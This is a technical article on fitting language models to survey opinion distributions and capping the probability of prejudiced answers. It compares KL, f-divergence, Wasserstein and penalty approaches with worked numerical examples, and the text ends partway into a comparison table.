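# Hard limits on harmful views when a language model is fitted to public opinion

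## What is being fitted, and what is being limited

A language model is a program that assigns a probability to every possible continuation of a text and writes by drawing from those probabilities. When it is given a survey question with lettered answers, its probabilities for the letters form a set of shares, much like poll results. To fit a model to public opinion, researchers adjust it until those shares match a real population's. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example that if 70% of the population holds an opinion, the model should produce it 70% of the time. Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, call a model with this property distributionally pluralistic.

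Populations hold prejudiced opinions too, and a well-fitted model expresses them about as often as the population does. A developer can deal with this by capping the total probability of harmful answers and then fitting everything else as closely as the cap allows.

### Why anyone fits a model to opinions

Most of the demand for models fitted to public opinion comes from survey research. Surveys are slow and expensive, and a model that predicts the answers in advance could help with the preparation. Suh, Jahanparast and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data*, want to use such models for pilot tests, for deciding which groups to over-sample, and for dry runs of the analysis before the real survey goes out. They say they do not want to replace respondents. Jo (2026), in *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties*, adds the case of a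 Californian voter who wants to know how the state is likely to vote on a ballot measure that has had little polling.

The other motive is to represent disagreement. Developers usually finish training a chat model with reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare answers and training pushes the model towards the preferred ones. Sorensen and colleagues object that this procedure fits the average preference and treats the variation between people as noise. On a question that splits the public 55 to 45, a model that always gives the majority answer leaves out 45% of the people it is supposed to represent. *Demographic Pluralism* (2026) makes the narrower point that the useful target is often the population's whole distribution over plausible answers rather than one representative answer.

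### One question, and two ways to measure a misfit

Suppose a survey asks how the law should treat some minority group and offers five answers. Of the respondents, 40% choose A, 24% choose B, 16% choose C, 8% choose D and 12% choose H. H is harmful. D is acceptable but is the closest answer to H. The developer wants the model to give H at most 1% of the time. The example is invented, so every result derived from it is calculated rather than measured.

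The five shares form a probability distribution, which just means that none is negative and that they add up to one: 0.40 + 0.24 + 0.16 + 0.08 + 0.12 = 1. The survey's shares are the target distribution. The usual measure of how far a model's distribution *q* lies from a target *p* is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence:

$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)=\sum_x p(x)\,\ln\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}$$

It is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise, and it changes when *p* and *q* trade places. Take a model that keeps H at 1% and gives the missing 11 points to A, so that its shares are 51, 24, 16, 8 and 1. B, C and D match the target and contribute nothing, which leaves two terms in each direction:

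- Forward KL, from target to model: 0.40 ln(0.40/0.51) + 0.12 ln(0.12/0.01) = −0.097 + 0.298 = 0.201.
- Reverse KL, from model to target: 0.51 ln(0.51/0.40) + 0.01 ln(0.01/0.12) = 0.124 − 0.025 = 0.099.

Forward KL weights each answer by how many people gave it, so a model scores badly if it rarely gives an answer that 12% of people gave. Reverse KL weights each answer by how often the model gives it, so an answer the model rarely gives adds little to the total. If the model never gives H, forward KL is infinite, while reverse KL (with A at 52%) is only 0.136.

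Go, Korbak and colleagues (2023) point out in *Aligning Language Models with Preferences through f-divergence Minimization* that the direction of the divergence does not affect the optimum if the model can match its target exactly, because the divergence in either direction is zero only at an exact match. When the model cannot match its target, the two directions can lead to different models. A cap deliberately prevents an exact match with the survey, so anyone who sets one should say which direction they are using.

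### How the fitting is done and how well it works

Suh and colleagues built a dataset called SubPOP from two long-running American survey programmes. It holds 3,362 questions and about 70,000 pairs, each made up of a population group and the share of that group that chose each answer. The researchers used 3,229 questions from the Pew Research Center's American Trends Panel for training and kept 133 from the General Social Survey for testing.

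Each training example names a group, such as people living in the South, and gives a question with its answer options. The researchers take the model's probabilities for the option letters and compute the forward KL divergence from the group's real answer shares. They then adjust a small set of added weights to reduce this divergence. They chose the forward direction because it pushes the model to cover every answer that many people give. When they trained the smallest model, Llama-2-7B, only on each group's most popular answer, its error on unseen questions was 0.163, compared with 0.106 when they trained it on the full shares.

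Those error figures are Wasserstein distances, which measure how much probability has to move and how far along the answer scale. *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (2026) explains why it is better to score with this distance than with KL. On a scale from "strongly agree" to "strongly disagree", KL treats a slip to the neighbouring answer the same as a slip to the opposite end.

Once H is limited, the choice of distance measure can change which of two models counts as the closer fit. If the five invented answers lie on a scale from A to H, moving 11 points from H to A gives a distance of 0.11 × 4 = 0.44 steps, while moving them to D gives only 0.11. Forward KL ranks the two the other way round, with 0.201 for the move to A and 0.229 for the move to D.

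On 500 contentious questions absent from the training data, Suh and colleagues cut the average distance from 0.173 to 0.106 for Llama-2-7B and from 0.138 to 0.094 for the much larger Llama-3-70B. Giving every option the same probability scores 0.178. Resampling real respondents and comparing them with themselves gives 0.031, which is roughly the lowest achievable distance. The researchers estimate that 25 times as much training data would bring one of their models to 0.07, still more than double the distance for real respondents.

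Jo's study is a single-author workshop paper that uses a far smaller model (Llama-3.2 with one billion parameters), but its result points the same way. One of its questions asks what priority the federal government should give to more spending on education. Of the respondents, 53.8% said a top priority, 34.0% important but not top, 8.2% a lower priority, and 3.9% said it should not be done. Jo trained on 70% of 1,506 such questions with cross-entropy, which differs from forward KL only by a constant that doesn't depend on the model. The mean Wasserstein distance was 0.22 before training and 0.13 on held-out questions afterwards. Jo also tried a method that needs less compute, flattening or sharpening all the model's probabilities with one global setting, which reduced the distance to 0.17 at best. That method cannot change the order of the answers, so it cannot correct a model that ranks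 a less popular answer first.

A fitted model is still not a faithful copy of the public. *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?* (2026) reports a preregistered test on 22 questions. Fine-tuning brought the spread of the simulated answers close to that of human answers (a mean variance of 0.09, against 0.10 for people and 0.06 without fine-tuning). But a standard statistical test distinguished the full distributions of simulated and human answers on 21 questions for one fine-tuned model and on all 22 for the other.

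*Simulating Respondents, Not Single Questions* (2026) notes that matching the shares on each question does not make one simulated person's answers coherent, and no question-by-question score can detect this problem. A limit on H can't detect it either. If 1% of simulated people give a harmful answer on each of ten questions, they could be the same few people every time or different people on each question.

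### Why the prejudice comes along

Forward KL and cross-entropy don't depend on what an answer says, so 12% of people choosing H counts the same as 12% preferring tea. If anything, forward KL favors keeping H, because it penalizes a model most heavily for dropping an answer that people give. SubPOP's training questions come from survey waves on racial attitudes, gender identity and religious tolerance, among other subjects. Wherever respondents gave prejudiced answers, the model was trained to reproduce them at the observed rate.

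People do give such answers. In *Social Bias or Social Desirability?*, Weeber, Hinz and colleagues (2026) asked roughly 500 people in Germany to read short descriptions of strangers and say how close they could imagine being to each, on a seven-point scale from "should not come to Germany" to "family member". The descriptions varied country of origin, religion, gender, employment and command of German simultaneously. Respondents kept a greater distance from Muslims, people from mostly Muslim countries and people who spoke no German, and the greatest distance from the unemployed.

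The researchers used descriptions because people tend to answer direct questions about a group politely. A target taken from direct questions may therefore understate the prejudice in the population. A model fitted to that target reproduces any understatement, so the 12% in the invented survey would be better read as the share of people willing to say H to a pollster.

Sorensen and colleagues write that one of the limitations of their proposal is that a distributionally pluralistic model gives common opinions more often even when they are harmful. They suggest that a "window of reasonableness" might help by leaving out answers that don't count as reasonable, but they do not define this window numerically.

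### Penalize, cap or remove

A developer who does not want to reproduce H at 12% has roughly three options. The first is to add a fixed penalty to the training objective for every unit of probability that the model gives to harmful answers. This lowers H by an amount that depends on how common H was to begin with, so a penalty that brings a rare view under 1% can leave a popular one well above it. The second is to set a maximum for H and have the training procedure adjust the pressure on H as needed to stay below it. The third and bluntest is to remove H and renormalize, dividing the remaining shares by 0.88 so that they again add up to one.

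Go and colleagues describe three kinds of preference. The first is a yes-or-no condition, such as a ban on curse words, and the matching target distribution excludes every text that breaks it. The second is a score, such as helpfulness, which training balances against staying close to the original model. The third is a property of the model's texts as a whole, such as the balance of men and women across them. A 1% limit on H is of this third kind, because one harmful answer does not violate it, but a thousand answers taken together might.

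The technical word for such a condition is a constraint, a requirement that a solution has to meet however good it is otherwise. Khalifa, Elsahar and Dymetman (2020), in *A Distributional Approach to Controlled Text Generation*, write constraints as required averages over everything the model produces. Their example asks that all texts be about sports and that half of them mention a female character. They call the demand about sports pointwise, since every single text has to meet it, and the demand about female characters distributional. For the survey question, score each answer 1 if it is H and 0 if it is not. The average under the target is 0.12 × 1 + 0.88 × 0 = 0.12, the cap allows 0.01, and the excess is 0.11. (Khalifa and colleagues ask for exact averages. A cap asks only that the average not exceed a value.)

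A Lagrange multiplier is a weight on that excess, which training adjusts until the constraint is just met. An exact copy of the survey has a forward KL of zero and an excess of 0.11, while the capped model, which moved 11 points to A, has a forward KL of 0.201 and no excess. The loss is the forward KL plus the weighted excess, so at a weight of 1 the copy has the lower loss, 0.11 against 0.201. Doubling the weight raises the copy's loss to 0.22, which is higher than the capped model's. A penalty uses the same sort of weight but keeps it at the value the developer chose, whether or not H ends up below 1%.

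### Should a model voice these views at all?

People who build simulators have good reason to want H uncapped. If a pollster pilots the question on 1,000 simulated respondents, a faithful model returns about 120 answers of H and a capped one returns about 10. A pollster using the capped model would conclude that almost no one holds the prejudice.

Sometimes prejudice is what is being studied. In *Identity, Cooperation and Framing Effects within Groups of Real and Simulated Humans*, Moon, Kang and colleagues (2026) simulated experiments in which one person divides a sum of money with another. In a 2014 study with real participants, Democrats gave fellow Democrats 0.66 more than they gave Republicans, and Republicans favoured their own side by 0.65. The closest simulation produced gaps of 0.70 and 0.60. A model with partisan dislike filtered out would have produced gaps near zero. Moon and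 colleagues also argue that the training that turns a raw model into a chat assistant weakens negative human traits in the model, so it under-represents the people who have them.

Models do sometimes make the public look better than it is. Some of the models that Weeber and colleagues tested reversed the human pattern and rated people from Syria as socially closer than people from Poland or Ukraine. *Mitigating Social Desirability Bias in Random Silicon Sampling* (2025) describes a similar bias towards socially acceptable answers on sensitive questions. A charity or ministry that relied on such output would overestimate the public's tolerance, and *Synthetic social data* (2025) warns that mistaking flawed data for genuine opinion can have severe consequences.

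The case against voicing H concerns a different reader, someone who asks an assistant a question and gets one draw from the distribution without ever seeing the table of shares. With H at 12%, roughly one user in eight would read a prejudiced statement from a product they may well trust, with nothing to mark it as a minority view. *Synthetic social data*, which raises the problem of misreported opinion, also warns that biased output could shape users' beliefs without their noticing. *Readable, Faithful, Used* (2026) adds that simulated group opinions can reinforce stereotypes, because they present a model's guess about a group as that group's own view, and that people can use them to fake public support.

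The same work weakens the simulators' argument from accuracy. In its tests with ordinary prompts, replacing a simulated person's entire demographic identity changed the model's answers by less than 2% of their error, and racial attributes were among the least reliable. A prejudiced answer is hard to defend as a faithful report of a group's views if the model would have given much the same answer for any group. This objection is weaker for models trained on survey shares, because those of Suh and colleagues did change their predictions with the group named in the prompt. Still, anyone who wants to keep H for the sake of realism ought to show first that the model's answers are realistic.

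Much of this dispute depends on what the model is asked to produce. Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues (2026), in *Emulate or Estimate?*, distinguish emulation, where the model answers as one respondent and the share giving each answer is counted over many runs, from estimation, where the model states those shares directly. On 59 questions about economics, they compared models before and after assistant training, measuring error as the share of answers that would have to change. For the largest pair, assistant training raised the error in emulation from 0.274 to 0.427 and lowered it in estimation from 0.223 to 0.185.

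A model used to estimate public opinion can report, without arguing for H, that 12% of people hold it. A cap should not be applied there, because it would make a correct figure false. It also should not be applied in emulation for research, where the analyst needs an accurate total and nobody takes a single simulated answer as advice.

The remaining use is emulation for an audience, such as simulated participants in a public discussion or an assistant that offers one sampled opinion at a time. This is the use where a cap makes sense, because the developer wants the spread of acceptable views to stay realistic and the harm comes from individual outputs. Unlike removal, a cap keeps H as a rare view, so the audience doesn't conclude that nobody holds it. Developers have to judge whether that benefit justifies ten prejudiced statements in a thousand for their product, and a developer who finds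 even one intolerable should set the cap at zero.

Before capping a general-purpose chatbot's fitted distribution, developers have to decide whose distribution it should match. Sorensen and colleagues raise this problem and note that for many open-ended questions nobody has the figures. A cap on a fitted distribution therefore suits a product built for a specific, surveyed population better than it suits an assistant meant for everyone.

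## What a limit does to the other opinions in the ideal case

Cutting H from 12% to 1% frees 11 percentage points, which the model has to give to other answers. The cap does not determine which answers get them. Shares of 51, 24, 16, 8 and 1 satisfy it, and so do shares of 40, 24, 16, 19 and 1. The developer wants the permitted distribution closest to the survey, so the result depends on how closeness is measured. Under both directions of KL divergence, and a large family of related measures, the closest distribution multiplies the share of every acceptable opinion by the same factor, 0.99/0.88 = 1.125. The shares become A 45%, B 27%, C 18%, D 9% and H 1%, so A remains five times as common as D, as in the survey.

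In the ideal case, the model can produce any set of shares for any question. A real network uses the same weights for every question, so it may be unable to produce the calculated distribution.

### The closest distribution that satisfies the cap

Mathematicians call the closest permitted distribution a projection, by analogy with projecting a point onto a plane. Khalifa and colleagues apply this idea to language models by looking for the model that diverges least from the original among all those that meet a requirement. In one experiment, only 7% of the biographies a model wrote were about women, and the researchers wanted half. The projection makes every biography of a woman 0.50/0.07 = 7.1 times as likely and every other biography 0.50/0.93 = 0.54 times as likely, so the relative frequencies within each group stay the same. In the survey problem, the target distribution takes the place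 of the original model.

Averaging two distributions that keep H at or below 1% gives a third that does so too. A set with this property is called convex. The statistics paper *Sequentially additive nonignorable missing data modeling using auxiliary marginal information* (2019) restates theorems of Liese and Vajda about projections onto convex sets. For a question with finitely many answers, a closest distribution always exists. It is unique if the measure of closeness is strictly convex and its smallest achievable value is finite. The finiteness condition matters when the cap is zero.

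The measures in question are the f-divergences, which compare the model's distribution *q* with the target *p* through the ratio of their probabilities:

$$D_f(q\,\|\,p)=\sum_x p(x)\,f\!\left(\frac{q(x)}{p(x)}\right)$$

Here *f* is a convex function, so a straight line between any two points on its graph never runs below the graph. It also satisfies *f*(1) = 0, so an answer whose share has not changed adds nothing. *Divergence based Ranked Preference Alignment for LLMs* (2026) lists the functions behind the common measures. When the model's distribution is listed first, *t* ln *t* gives reverse KL and −ln *t* gives forward KL. (Papers that list the target first swap these two labels.) The function (*t* − 1)² gives Pearson's chi-squared divergence, and (√*t* − 1)² gives the Hellinger distance. These four functions are strictly convex, so their graphs have no straight sections. Total variation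 uses ½|*t* − 1|, which is convex but not strictly convex because its graph is two straight lines meeting at *t* = 1.

### Why the proportions stay the same

Let *h* be the survey's share of harmful answers (0.12), *s* the model's share, *c* the cap (0.01) and *G* the set of acceptable answers. The proof uses Jensen's inequality. For a convex function *f*, the average of *f* over several numbers is at least *f* of their average. If *f* is strictly convex, the two are equal only when all the numbers are the same.

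The numbers to average are the ratios *q*(*x*)/*p*(*x*) of the acceptable answers, each weighted by its share of the acceptable part of the survey. However the model divides up its acceptable probability, this average comes out the same, because *p*(*x*) cancels:

$$\sum_{x\in G}\frac{p(x)}{1-h}\cdot\frac{q(x)}{p(x)}=\frac{1-s}{1-h}$$

Jensen's inequality therefore puts a floor under the acceptable answers' part of the divergence:

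$$\sum_{x\in G}p(x)\,f\!\left(\frac{q(x)}{p(x)}\right)\;\ge\;(1-h)\,f\!\left(\frac{1-s}{1-h}\right)$$

A model reaches the floor if all the acceptable answers have the same ratio, which is proportional rescaling. If *f* is strictly convex, no other division reaches it. The same reasoning applies inside the harmful set, so if there are several harmful answers, they also keep their proportions to one another. Adding the two parts gives the lowest divergence available for each value of *s*:

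$$F(s)=(1-h)\,f\!\left(\frac{1-s}{1-h}\right)+h\,f\!\left(\frac{s}{h}\right)$$

The last step is to choose *s*. *F* is convex and equals zero at *s* = *h*. It is never negative, because the two ratios inside it average to one and Jensen's inequality applies again. *F* therefore cannot rise as *s* increases towards *h*, and if *f* is strictly convex, *F* strictly decreases. If the survey's share *h* is above the cap, the best allowed value of *s* is the cap itself. If *h* is at or below the cap, the best value is *h*, and the model copies the survey.

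The running question illustrates the inequality. If a model gives all 11 points to A, the ratios are 1.275, 1, 1 and 1, and their weighted average is 1.125. Rescaling instead makes all four ratios 1.125. The acceptable answers contribute −0.097 to forward KL in the first case and −0.104 in the second. H adds 0.298 in both, so forward KL is lower with rescaling, at 0.195 compared with 0.201.

### Jeffrey's rule

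Philosophers know the same formula as a rule for changing one's mind. Richard Jeffrey asked what people should do when evidence makes some event more or less probable without making it certain. He proposed that they divide the possibilities into non-overlapping groups, set a new probability for each group, and leave the proportions inside every group alone:

$$P^*(x)=\sum_i P(x\mid E_i)\,P^*(E_i)$$

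When the acceptable answers form one group and H the other, opinion A receives (0.40/0.88) × 0.99 = 0.45. *Updating Subjective Probability* (Diaconis and Zabell, 1982) illustrates the rule with a racing problem from a 1901 textbook. News in favour of one horse reduces its chance of losing in the ratio 18 to 11. That horse loses if either of the other two wins, so their chances of winning shrink in the same ratio.

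Diaconis and Zabell also prove that the rule gives the closest distribution once the group probabilities are fixed. They prove this for total variation, Hellinger distance and KL in the fifth section of their article. In the sixth, they use results of the mathematician Imre Csiszár to extend it to every f-divergence, and add that the solution is unique if *f* is strictly convex. Both theorems fix the group probabilities exactly, whereas a cap only sets a maximum, so the proof above needed its second step, which raises *s* to the cap. *A definition of conditional probability distribution with non-stochastic information* (2011) describes the version with an inequality, where KL is minimized while some average is kept above zero. For the survey question, that average is 0.01 minus the model's share of H, and it may also equal zero.

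*Reformulation Invariance and the Axiomatic Foundations of Inference* (Trésor, van de Laar and de Vries, preprint, June 2026) works in the opposite direction, starting from what a sensible method of inference should do and deriving which divergences comply. Its example is estimating where people are in a building. Learning only that the first floor holds seven people instead of five is no reason to change the share of them in each room on that floor. The survey question corresponds to a building with four rooms on one floor, for the acceptable answers, and one room on another, for the harmful answer. The paper proves, under some technical assumptions, that among divergences that are sums over the answers, only the f-divergences agree with ordinary conditioning, which rules out some possibilities and keeps the rest in proportion. A developer who wants the acceptable opinions to keep their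 proportions therefore has good reason to choose an f-divergence, and any strictly convex one will work for a plain cap.

Whether the proportions *should* stay the same is a separate question. Diaconis and Zabell say the person applying the rule must judge this, and write that "Mathematics has nothing to offer here." In the survey case the judgment looks easy at first, because the cap is based on the developer's view of harm and contains no information about whether people prefer A to B.

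The people who chose H are probably not a random sample of the public. If the pollster removed H from the questionnaire, many of them might choose D, the nearest answer, and D could end up well above 9%. A model meant to predict the results of that shorter questionnaire therefore should not use proportional rescaling. Rescaling is right for a model meant to show an audience how the holders of acceptable views are divided, because those people did split 40 to 24 to 16 to 8. The products for which a cap makes sense have this second purpose.

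### Measures that divide the freed points differently

Minimizing either of two popular distance measures gives a different result from Jeffrey's rule, so Diaconis and Zabell's remark that the rule agrees with "virtually every minimum-distance rule" is too strong. The following table compares four ways of dividing the 11 points, with H at 1% in each. Squared error here is the sum of the squared changes in the shares. Earth mover's distance (also called Wasserstein distance) assumes the answers lie on a scale in the order A, B, C, D, H.

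| Division of the 11 points | A, B, C, D (%) | Forward KL | Reverse KL | Squared error | Earth mover's distance (steps) | Total variation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| In proportion | 45, 27, 18, 9 | 0.195 | 0.092 | 0.0160 | 0.340 | 0.110 |
| Equally | 42.75, 26.75, 18.75, 10.75 | 0.197 | 0.094 | 0.0151 | 0.275 | 0.110 |
| All to A | 51, 24, 16, 8 | 0.201 | 0.099 | 0.0242 | 0.440 | 0.110 |
| All to D | 40, 24, 16, 19 | 0.229 | 0.140 | 0.0242 | 0.110 | 0.110 |

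Even where the proportional answer minimizes forward KL, equal division raises it by only about 1%, because most of the total comes from H. The loss alone is therefore a poor check on the acceptable opinions, since a model whose loss is within 1% of the theoretical minimum could still give D at 10.75% instead of 9%.

Minimizing squared error adds the same 11/4 = 2.75 points to every acceptable answer. *Update of prior probabilities by minimal divergence* (Naudts, 2019) proves that minimizing the Hellinger distance keeps the proportions inside each group, while minimizing squared error shifts every member of a group by an equal amount. Naudts describes the squared-error result as mixing the original distribution with a uniform one, which loses detail. In the example, A grows by 7% and D by 34%, so A falls from five times as common as D to four times. An acceptable answer that nobody chose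 would gain as many points as the most popular one. The result is absurd for free text, because the model would have to spread the 11 points evenly over every possible harmless string, and nearly all of those are gibberish.

Naudts's formula also works only if no share falls below zero, which can happen to a small share when equal amounts are subtracted. Suppose the 12% consisted of two harmful answers, one at 10% and one at 2%. Removing 5.5 points from each would leave the second at −3.5%. The best permitted solution under squared error is to delete the rarer answer and keep the other at 1%, whereas proportional rescaling keeps both, at 0.83% and 0.17%.

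Philosophers' main objection to squared error as a rule for revising beliefs also applies to simulated respondents. Eva, Hartmann and Rafiee Rad (2019), in *Learning From Conditionals*, recount an example from Levinstein. Someone is almost sure that the car behind a door is red and that ghosts do not exist, and then glimpses a car that does not look red. Under squared error, this person should become roughly undecided about ghosts. A similar problem arises when simulated respondents answer two unrelated questions. Suppose that 90% prefer tea and 10% coffee, regardless of their answer to the question about the minority. If a developer caps H at 1% and minimizes squared error over the ten combinations of answers, the share preferring coffee rises to 14.3%, whereas proportional rescaling leaves it at 10%.

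Earth mover's distance gives all 11 points to D, which rises from 8% to 19% and overtakes C. *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* computes the distance from cumulative shares, the share of people at or before each point on the scale:

$$W_1(p,q)=\sum_k |F_p(k)-F_q(k)|$$

The cumulative share up to D is 0.88 in the survey and must be at least 0.99 under the cap, so that term adds at least 0.11 to the distance. The other terms are zero only if A, B and C keep their survey shares, so the distance is smallest when all 11 points taken from H go to D. If H instead lay between two acceptable answers on the scale, any division of the 11 points between those two neighbours would give the same distance of 0.11, so minimising the distance would not determine the split.

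The same property shows up in work without a cap. *Speak vs. Know* (2026) compares ways of getting a distribution of answers out of a model, using both total variation and earth mover's distance. One method reads the shares off the model's probabilities, which usually pile up on a single option next to the most popular human answer. That method came closer to the best one under earth mover's distance, which adds only a small penalty for excess probability on a neighbouring answer. Under a cap, the neighbour of a harmful answer is likely to be the mildest form of the same prejudice. A measure that favours moving all the removed probability there would more than double the share of the opinion that a developer might least want to promote.

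Total variation does not determine how the freed points are divided among the other answers. Grief-Albert and colleagues define it as the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event. The probability of the event "the answer is H" already differs by 0.11, so every division gives the same total variation as long as no acceptable answer falls below its survey share. Proportional rescaling is one of the minimizers, but so is giving all the freed points to A or all of them to D. Diaconis and Zabell also note that the minimizer is not unique. If a developer trains with total variation, incidental details of the training procedure determine the division.

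Work in this field often trains a model on one measure and scores it on another. Suh and colleagues train with forward KL and Jo with the equivalent cross-entropy, but both score with Wasserstein (earth mover's) distance. Without a cap this does no harm, because an exact copy of the survey is best on either measure. Under the cap, the best model depends on the measure. The ideal model for forward KL is 0.34 steps from the survey on Wasserstein distance, about three times as far as the model that gives everything to D, which is 0.11 steps away. A developer who picks the training run with the best Wasserstein score would therefore favour runs that inflate D.

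Some developers may still prefer earth mover's distance as the objective. *WARP* (2026) tests it in a system that picks texts for a language model to draw on, so that the opinions in them match a population's. Over 156 queries, with another language model as the only judge, a version that minimized a KL-type divergence won 72% of its decided comparisons against ordinary retrieval, and the same algorithm with earth mover's distance won 7 percentage points more. The advantage mostly vanished on one set of reviews where opinions were spread almost evenly. These results concern matching a whole population and involve no forbidden answer, so they don't show how earth mover's distance would behave with a cap. One workable compromise is to take the proportionally rescaled survey as the new target and measure every distance from it, because all the measures then give the same ideal model again.

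### When f-divergences disagree with one another

The agreement among f-divergences depends on the limit being a maximum on the total probability of a set of answers. Eva and colleagues show that the divergences no longer agree when the limit applies to a conditional probability. Suppose the developer requires that H make up at most one in ten of the D and H answers. In the survey, H makes up 12 out of 20.

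Forward KL keeps the combined share of D and H at 20% but splits it into 18% for D and 2% for H, leaving A, B and C unchanged. Reverse KL shrinks the combined share to 12.6%, with 11.3% for D and 1.3% for H, and raises A, B and C to 43.7%, 26.2% and 17.5%. Both solutions satisfy the requirement, but D more than doubles under forward KL and grows by two fifths under reverse KL. Eva and colleagues favour forward KL because it also minimizes expected inaccuracy under a logarithmic score, though they acknowledge that people who measure inaccuracy differently may not accept this reason. Different f-divergences can also give different results when the limit applies to graded harm scores or to averages.

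Overlapping limits have the same effect. Diaconis and Zabell take a two-by-two table with a quarter of the probability in each cell, and require one row and one column to hold two thirds each. Minimizing KL puts 4/9 in the cell where they cross, while minimizing total variation puts 5/12 there. They conclude that people should be cautious about any claim that only one way of revising probabilities is correct.

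### A cap and a penalty compared

A cap amounts to a charge that is zero while H stays within the limit and infinite once H exceeds it. With a fixed penalty of λ, the developer instead minimizes

$$\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)+\lambda\,q(H)$$

The solution is exponential tilting, which multiplies the survey's share of H by *e*^(−λ) and renormalizes. All the acceptable answers grow by the same factor, so in the ideal case a penalty preserves their proportions as well as a cap does. The two methods differ in how much of H remains.

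Tilting divides the odds of H, meaning its share divided by the combined share of all other opinions, by *e*^λ. In the survey the odds are 0.12/0.88 = 0.1364. At the cap they are 0.01/0.99 = 0.0101, which is 13.5 times smaller. A penalty of λ = ln 13.5 = 2.60 therefore brings H to 1% on this question. The next table applies the same penalty to questions on which the harmful view is more or less popular.

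| Harmful share in the survey | With a 1% cap | With a penalty of ln 13.5 | Penalty needed for exactly 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 1% | 4.7% | 4.19 |
| 12% | 1% | 1% | 2.60 |
| 3% | 1% | 0.23% | 1.12 |
| 0.5% | 0.5% (no change) | 0.04% | none |

On the question where prejudice is most widespread, the penalty leaves the prejudiced view at almost five times the limit. Where prejudice is rare, the penalty suppresses it far more than the limit requires, so the acceptable answers gain more probability than necessary. Raising λ to 4.19 would bring the 40% view down to 1%, but it would also cut the 12% view to 0.21% and the 3% view to 0.05%. No single value of λ gives 1% on all three questions. A cap acts like a penalty with a separate weight for each question, and that weight is zero wherever the survey already meets the limit.

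Forward KL, the direction that Suh and colleagues use in training, leads to the same conclusion with different numbers. A penalty of 11.1 lowers H from 12% to 1%. Where H has 40% in the survey, the same penalty lowers it to 3.4%, and where it has 3%, to 0.25%. The penalty has to be larger than with reverse KL because the forward KL loss rises more steeply as the model makes an answer that people gave rarer.

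The penalty's one advantage is that it keeps more popular prejudices more common than less popular ones, at 4.7%, 1% and 0.23%, whereas the cap reduces all three to 1%. Someone who reads a capped model's answers on many questions cannot tell a prejudice that 40% of people hold from one that 3% hold. That is a loss for anybody studying prejudice, but they have little reason to use a cap anyway. If a company promises its users no more than a fixed share of harmful answers to any question, only the cap guarantees that limit.

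### What the cap costs

Even the best capped model lies some distance from the survey, and no amount of training can remove that distance. Diaconis and Zabell point out that the smallest distance between the whole distributions equals the distance between the group totals. The cost of the cap therefore depends only on the share of H before and after, however the acceptable opinions are divided:

- Forward KL: 0.12 ln(0.12/0.01) + 0.88 ln(0.88/0.99) = 0.298 − 0.104 = 0.195.
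- Reverse KL: 0.01 ln(0.01/0.12) + 0.99 ln(0.99/0.88) = −0.025 + 0.117 = 0.092.

The capped model gives the answers of 88% of respondents 1.125 times the probability they had in the survey, and gives the answers of the other 12% one twelfth of it. The logarithms of these changes average −0.195 over all respondents, and forward KL is this average with the sign reversed. It rises steeply with the popularity of the harmful view. With the same 1% cap, it is 0.013 if 3% of people hold the view and 1.175 if 40% do. A developer who compares losses across questions should first subtract this unavoidable part, or the questions where harmful views are most common will look like the ones the model has learned worst.

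Tightening the cap has very different effects in the two directions:

| Cap on H | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.195 | 0.092 |
| 0.1% | 0.463 | 0.122 |
| 0.01% | 0.738 | 0.127 |
| 0 | infinite | 0.128 |

Each tenfold tightening of the cap adds roughly 0.12 × ln 10 = 0.28 to forward KL, which grows without bound as the cap approaches zero. At a cap of zero the term for H becomes 0.12 ln(0.12/0), and Go and colleagues define forward KL as infinite whenever the model gives zero probability to something that occurs in the target. Forward KL measures how well the model accounts for the answers people actually gave, so a single respondent who chose H is enough to refute a model that gives H zero probability. Reverse KL levels off at −ln 0.88 = 0.128, because an answer that the model never gives adds nothing to it.

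*Language Model Decoding as Direct Metrics Optimization* (2023) calls forward KL zero-avoiding and reverse KL zero-forcing. Minimizing reverse KL gives zero probability to any answer absent from the target and tends to neglect rare answers. In the ideal case with a positive cap, both directions give the same solution of 45, 27, 18, 9 and 1, so D's share is not reduced for being rare.

At a cap of zero the difference does matter, because forward KL is infinite for every model that never gives H, so it can't distinguish a model that divides the acceptable opinions faithfully from one that gives A every time. The uniqueness theorem does not apply, since it requires the smallest value to be finite. Reverse KL still has a single best answer of 45.5%, 27.3%, 18.2% and 9.1%, which are the survey's shares among people who did not choose H. *Unnormalized Measures in Information Theory* (2022) notes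 that conditioning of this kind is a special case of projection. A developer who wants to train with forward KL and allow no harmful answers should therefore delete H from the target and renormalize before training. Forward KL to the new target is finite again, and it reaches zero when the model gives the acceptable opinions in the target's proportions.

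## Deciding what the limit counts and where it applies

Proportional rescaling is the best response to an upper limit on the total share of a fixed set of answers to one question from one population. But developers have reasons to write the limit differently, such as by scoring answers by how harmful they are, setting one limit for a whole questionnaire, or applying it to a particular group of people. Most of these choices change the balance among acceptable opinions, sometimes by more than the limit itself does.

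### A yes-or-no set or a graded score

A yes-or-no limit needs a rule that sorts every answer into harmful or acceptable. Many automatic judges of harm work this way, but *HarmMetric Eval* (2025) shows how much their criteria differ. Some check only whether a text is unsafe, while others also check whether it is relevant and useful to the person who requested it. A common older method counts any text without a refusal phrase such as "I'm sorry" as harmful. On the survey question, that method would count all five answers as harmful because none is a refusal.

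Other judges give grades. In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025), OpenAI researchers sorted unsafe responses into four levels, from negligible to high, based on the potential severity of the harm and its likelihood. They used these levels alongside a yes-or-no count and found that a new training method made unsafe responses rarer and milder. Grades are useful for measurement, but a limit on the average grade behaves very differently from a cap.

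Suppose the developer scores A at 0, B at 0.1, C at 0.3, D at 0.5 and H at 1. The survey's average score is 0.024 + 0.048 + 0.040 + 0.120 = 0.232. The developer now lowers the permitted average until H falls to 1%. Under reverse KL, the closest distribution comes from exponential tilting:

$$q(x)=\frac{p(x)\,e^{-\beta s(x)}}{\sum_y p(y)\,e^{-\beta s(y)}}$$

Here *s*(*x*) is the score of answer *x*. H reaches 1% at β = 2.88, when the average score is 0.081. Before renormalization, A keeps all of its weight, D keeps 24% (*e*^(−1.44)) and H keeps 6%. The table compares this result with other rules.

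| Rule | A | B | C | D | H |
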